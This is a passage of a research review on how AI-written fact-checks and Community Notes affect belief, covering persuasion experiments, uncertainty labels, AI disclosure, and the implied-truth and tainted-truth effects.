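| Inform without trying to persuade | 11.6 points |
| Persuade, but keep replies as short as possible | 13.8 points |
| Persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |

Removing the attempt to persuade had no detectable effect, and neither did cutting the length of the replies by about half. Removing the facts made the replies much less effective. The version without evidence still told people that the theory was false and used more stories and appeals to empathy, but these did little to make up for the missing facts.

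In a second experiment with GPT-5.2, a single message tailored to the person's belief reduced that belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 points for a full conversation and 1.4 for a conversation about an unrelated topic. The single message's effect is encouraging for written fact-checks, which usually have only one chance to convince a reader.

These results support relying on facts, but they don't show that flat language is better than lively language, because a model told to inform may still write vividly. The first experiment could also reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, more than half of the standard effect. Because Costello and colleagues asked only about conspiracy theories that participants believed, they could not measure discernment. He and colleagues cite a preliminary study in which LLMs were as good at increasing belief in conspiracy theories as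 at reducing it, so a convincing argument from a model is not a sign that the argument is right.

Readers seem to want a reason as well as a verdict. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) describes an experiment in which people trusted simple warning flags less than notes that explained why a post was misleading. The explanation mattered more than general trust in the notes' writers. Raters on X also often praised AI-written notes for their sources and unbiased language.

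It is less clear how much the links themselves help. The experiment by He and colleagues asked for sources in every condition, so it could not isolate the links' effect. Links may also lead readers to trust notes more than they should, because LLMs often cite pages that don't support their claims. A good test would give some readers a source that supports the note and others one that doesn't, then compare their trust.

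*More Than Just Warnings* (Tang, Rohles and colleagues, 2025) compared labels that give a percentage, such as "80% likely to be true", with labels that don't, such as "true". Each of the 537 participants judged one health post before and after seeing a fictional AI's assessment. They found percentages more informative and were more willing to use a system that gave them. The experiment found no clear difference in how far participants changed their minds, but it was not precise enough to show that the two labels work equally well.

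Tang and colleagues chose the percentages at random, from 60 to 95 per cent for true claims and from 5 to 40 per cent for false ones. Higher figures still made people somewhat more confident in the true claims, so an uncalibrated percentage can mislead readers, as an uncalibrated certainty score misled reviewers. For false claims, the exact figure made no detectable difference, perhaps because people read anything below 50 per cent as "false". Some participants found figures such as 60 per cent confusing because they seemed close to an even split.

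**Stated uncertainty.** Uncertain verdicts had different effects in the two headline experiments. ChatGPT's uncertainty made people more likely to believe false headlines, while GPT-5.1's "unverifiable" label usually lowered trust, even in some true headlines. The wording may explain part of the difference. ChatGPT often wrote that something was possible but that it had no information about it, which could sound like mild support, while "unverifiable" sounds more like a warning.

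For the station rumour, a label of "not enough evidence" might therefore reassure some readers and alarm others. A narrower statement, such as "the operator had not commented by 3 pm", would probably be harder to misunderstand, but none of these experiments compared such a statement with an ordinary verdict.

A short disclosure that AI was used may do little harm to trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), Prajod, Cools and colleagues had 40 people read news articles with no disclosure, a single line about the use of AI, or a detailed description that mentioned human review. Only the detailed version lowered trust and willingness to subscribe. Both disclosures made people more likely to check an article's source, and the detailed one had the larger effect.

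About two thirds of participants preferred the detailed version, even though it lowered trust. More checking is also a good result for a fact-checking system, which aims for readers to trust accurate output and question the rest. The study was small and used ordinary news articles, so its results may not apply to verdicts. Costello and colleagues found that warning people that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably reduce persuasion.

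Overall, dull presentation seems to help when it leaves room for evidence and keeps the text short. None of these studies compared neutral and lively versions of a fact-check with the same facts, sources and verdict, so the effect of a flat tone by itself is untested. They also provide little evidence about what happens when someone reads calm, confident verdicts every day and later learns that several were wrong.

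### Unlabelled falsehoods and doubted truths

A warning on one false post can make other false posts seem more believable, which is called the implied truth effect. Readers who often see warnings may assume that a post without one has passed a check, when nobody has checked it. He et al. cite a 2020 study that found the effect, but they did not test it because their chatbot checked every headline.

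Readers are partly right to draw this conclusion, and they have more reason to draw it when the system catches more of the false posts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are false, and the system never puts a warning on a true one. If it catches 60 of the false posts, 40 of the remaining 940 are false, or about 4 per cent, so a post without a warning is less likely to be false than the average post. If it catches only seven, 93 of the remaining 993 are false, or 9.4 per cent, which is barely below the original 10 per cent. The second case is closer to what NewsGuard found for election falsehoods on X.

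Most experiments on warnings can't measure how labelling some false posts affects belief in the unlabelled ones. In Horne's study, for example, every false post in the warning groups had a label. A better design would label only some of the false posts and compare belief in the rest with belief in the same posts when no warnings appear.

Wrong warnings make people doubt accurate information. Researchers call this the tainted truth effect, and both headline experiments found it when a model labeled a true headline false.

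*Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis, found that people are generally too sceptical when judging headlines and so inclined to doubt true ones. This bias was about twice as strong in studies that showed pictures with the headlines as in those that showed text alone, but there was no detectable difference in how well people told true headlines from false ones.

An intervention that improves discernment can still leave people with more mistaken beliefs if most of what they read is true. Suppose someone reads 95 true items and five false ones, and warnings lower belief in the false items by 20 percentage points and in the true ones by two. Discernment rises by 18 points, but the reader accepts, on average, one fewer false item and rejects about two more true ones.

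Confirming accurate claims can counter this scepticism. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, human fact-checks improved discernment mainly by raising belief in true headlines, which rose by 15.6 points, while belief in false ones hardly changed. Correct "true" verdicts from GPT-5.1 also increased trust by about one point on the five-point scale.

Confirming a true claim probably helps most when people doubt it. In Tang and colleagues' study, "true" assessments changed opinions by an average of 1.8 points on a scale from −10 to +10, while "false" ones changed them by 3.4. The researchers think "true" assessments had less effect because most posts had seemed believable from the start. A system that confirmed the minister's burglary figure with a link to the official table could be useful to doubters, especially since fact-checkers rarely publish "true" verdicts.

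### Community Notes, trust and sharing

Most research on the effects of Community Notes covers notes written by people. The studies of belief and sharing below all predate AI writers. According to Indicator, AI writers wrote an average of 11 per cent of helpful notes in December 2025 and about 18 per cent in early January.

*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people were less likely to believe or share misleading posts after seeing either a note or links to related news articles. Notes worked better for positive rumours, and articles for negative ones.

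The evidence on sharing is mixed. The same paper cites one analysis that found notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by an average of 61 per cent, and a later one by the same team that found no effect on engagement. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) found that posts gained fewer reposts after receiving a note. Notes written at or below the reading level of a ten- or eleven-year-old reduced the growth in reposts by 47 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the most difficult notes. Simple wording may have helped, but the easier notes may also have dealt with simpler claims.

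Timing could explain much of the disagreement. Suppose a false post would get 1,000 reposts without a note, and a note that halves later reposts appears after the first 800. It prevents 100 reposts, or 10 per cent of the total. If it had appeared after 400, it would have prevented 300. The professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* complained that notes often arrive too late to do much good.

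*Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025), a review of the research, reports that users are more likely to delete a misleading post once it has a note. But notes also lead to angrier replies, and they can draw attention to a post and bring its author more likes and followers. Counting reposts alone therefore misses some of a note's effects.

AI writers might increase the benefits of notes by getting them to raters sooner, since X's own writer often proposes a note before anyone else. *Fact-checking at a crossroads* cites a small experiment in which people rated AI-written summaries of several notes as more helpful than the best existing note. Neither speed nor a good rating shows that readers' beliefs became more accurate. To test that, researchers could show people AI-written and human-written notes on the same true and false posts, including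 some wrong notes, and ask them what they believe immediately afterward and again a few weeks later.
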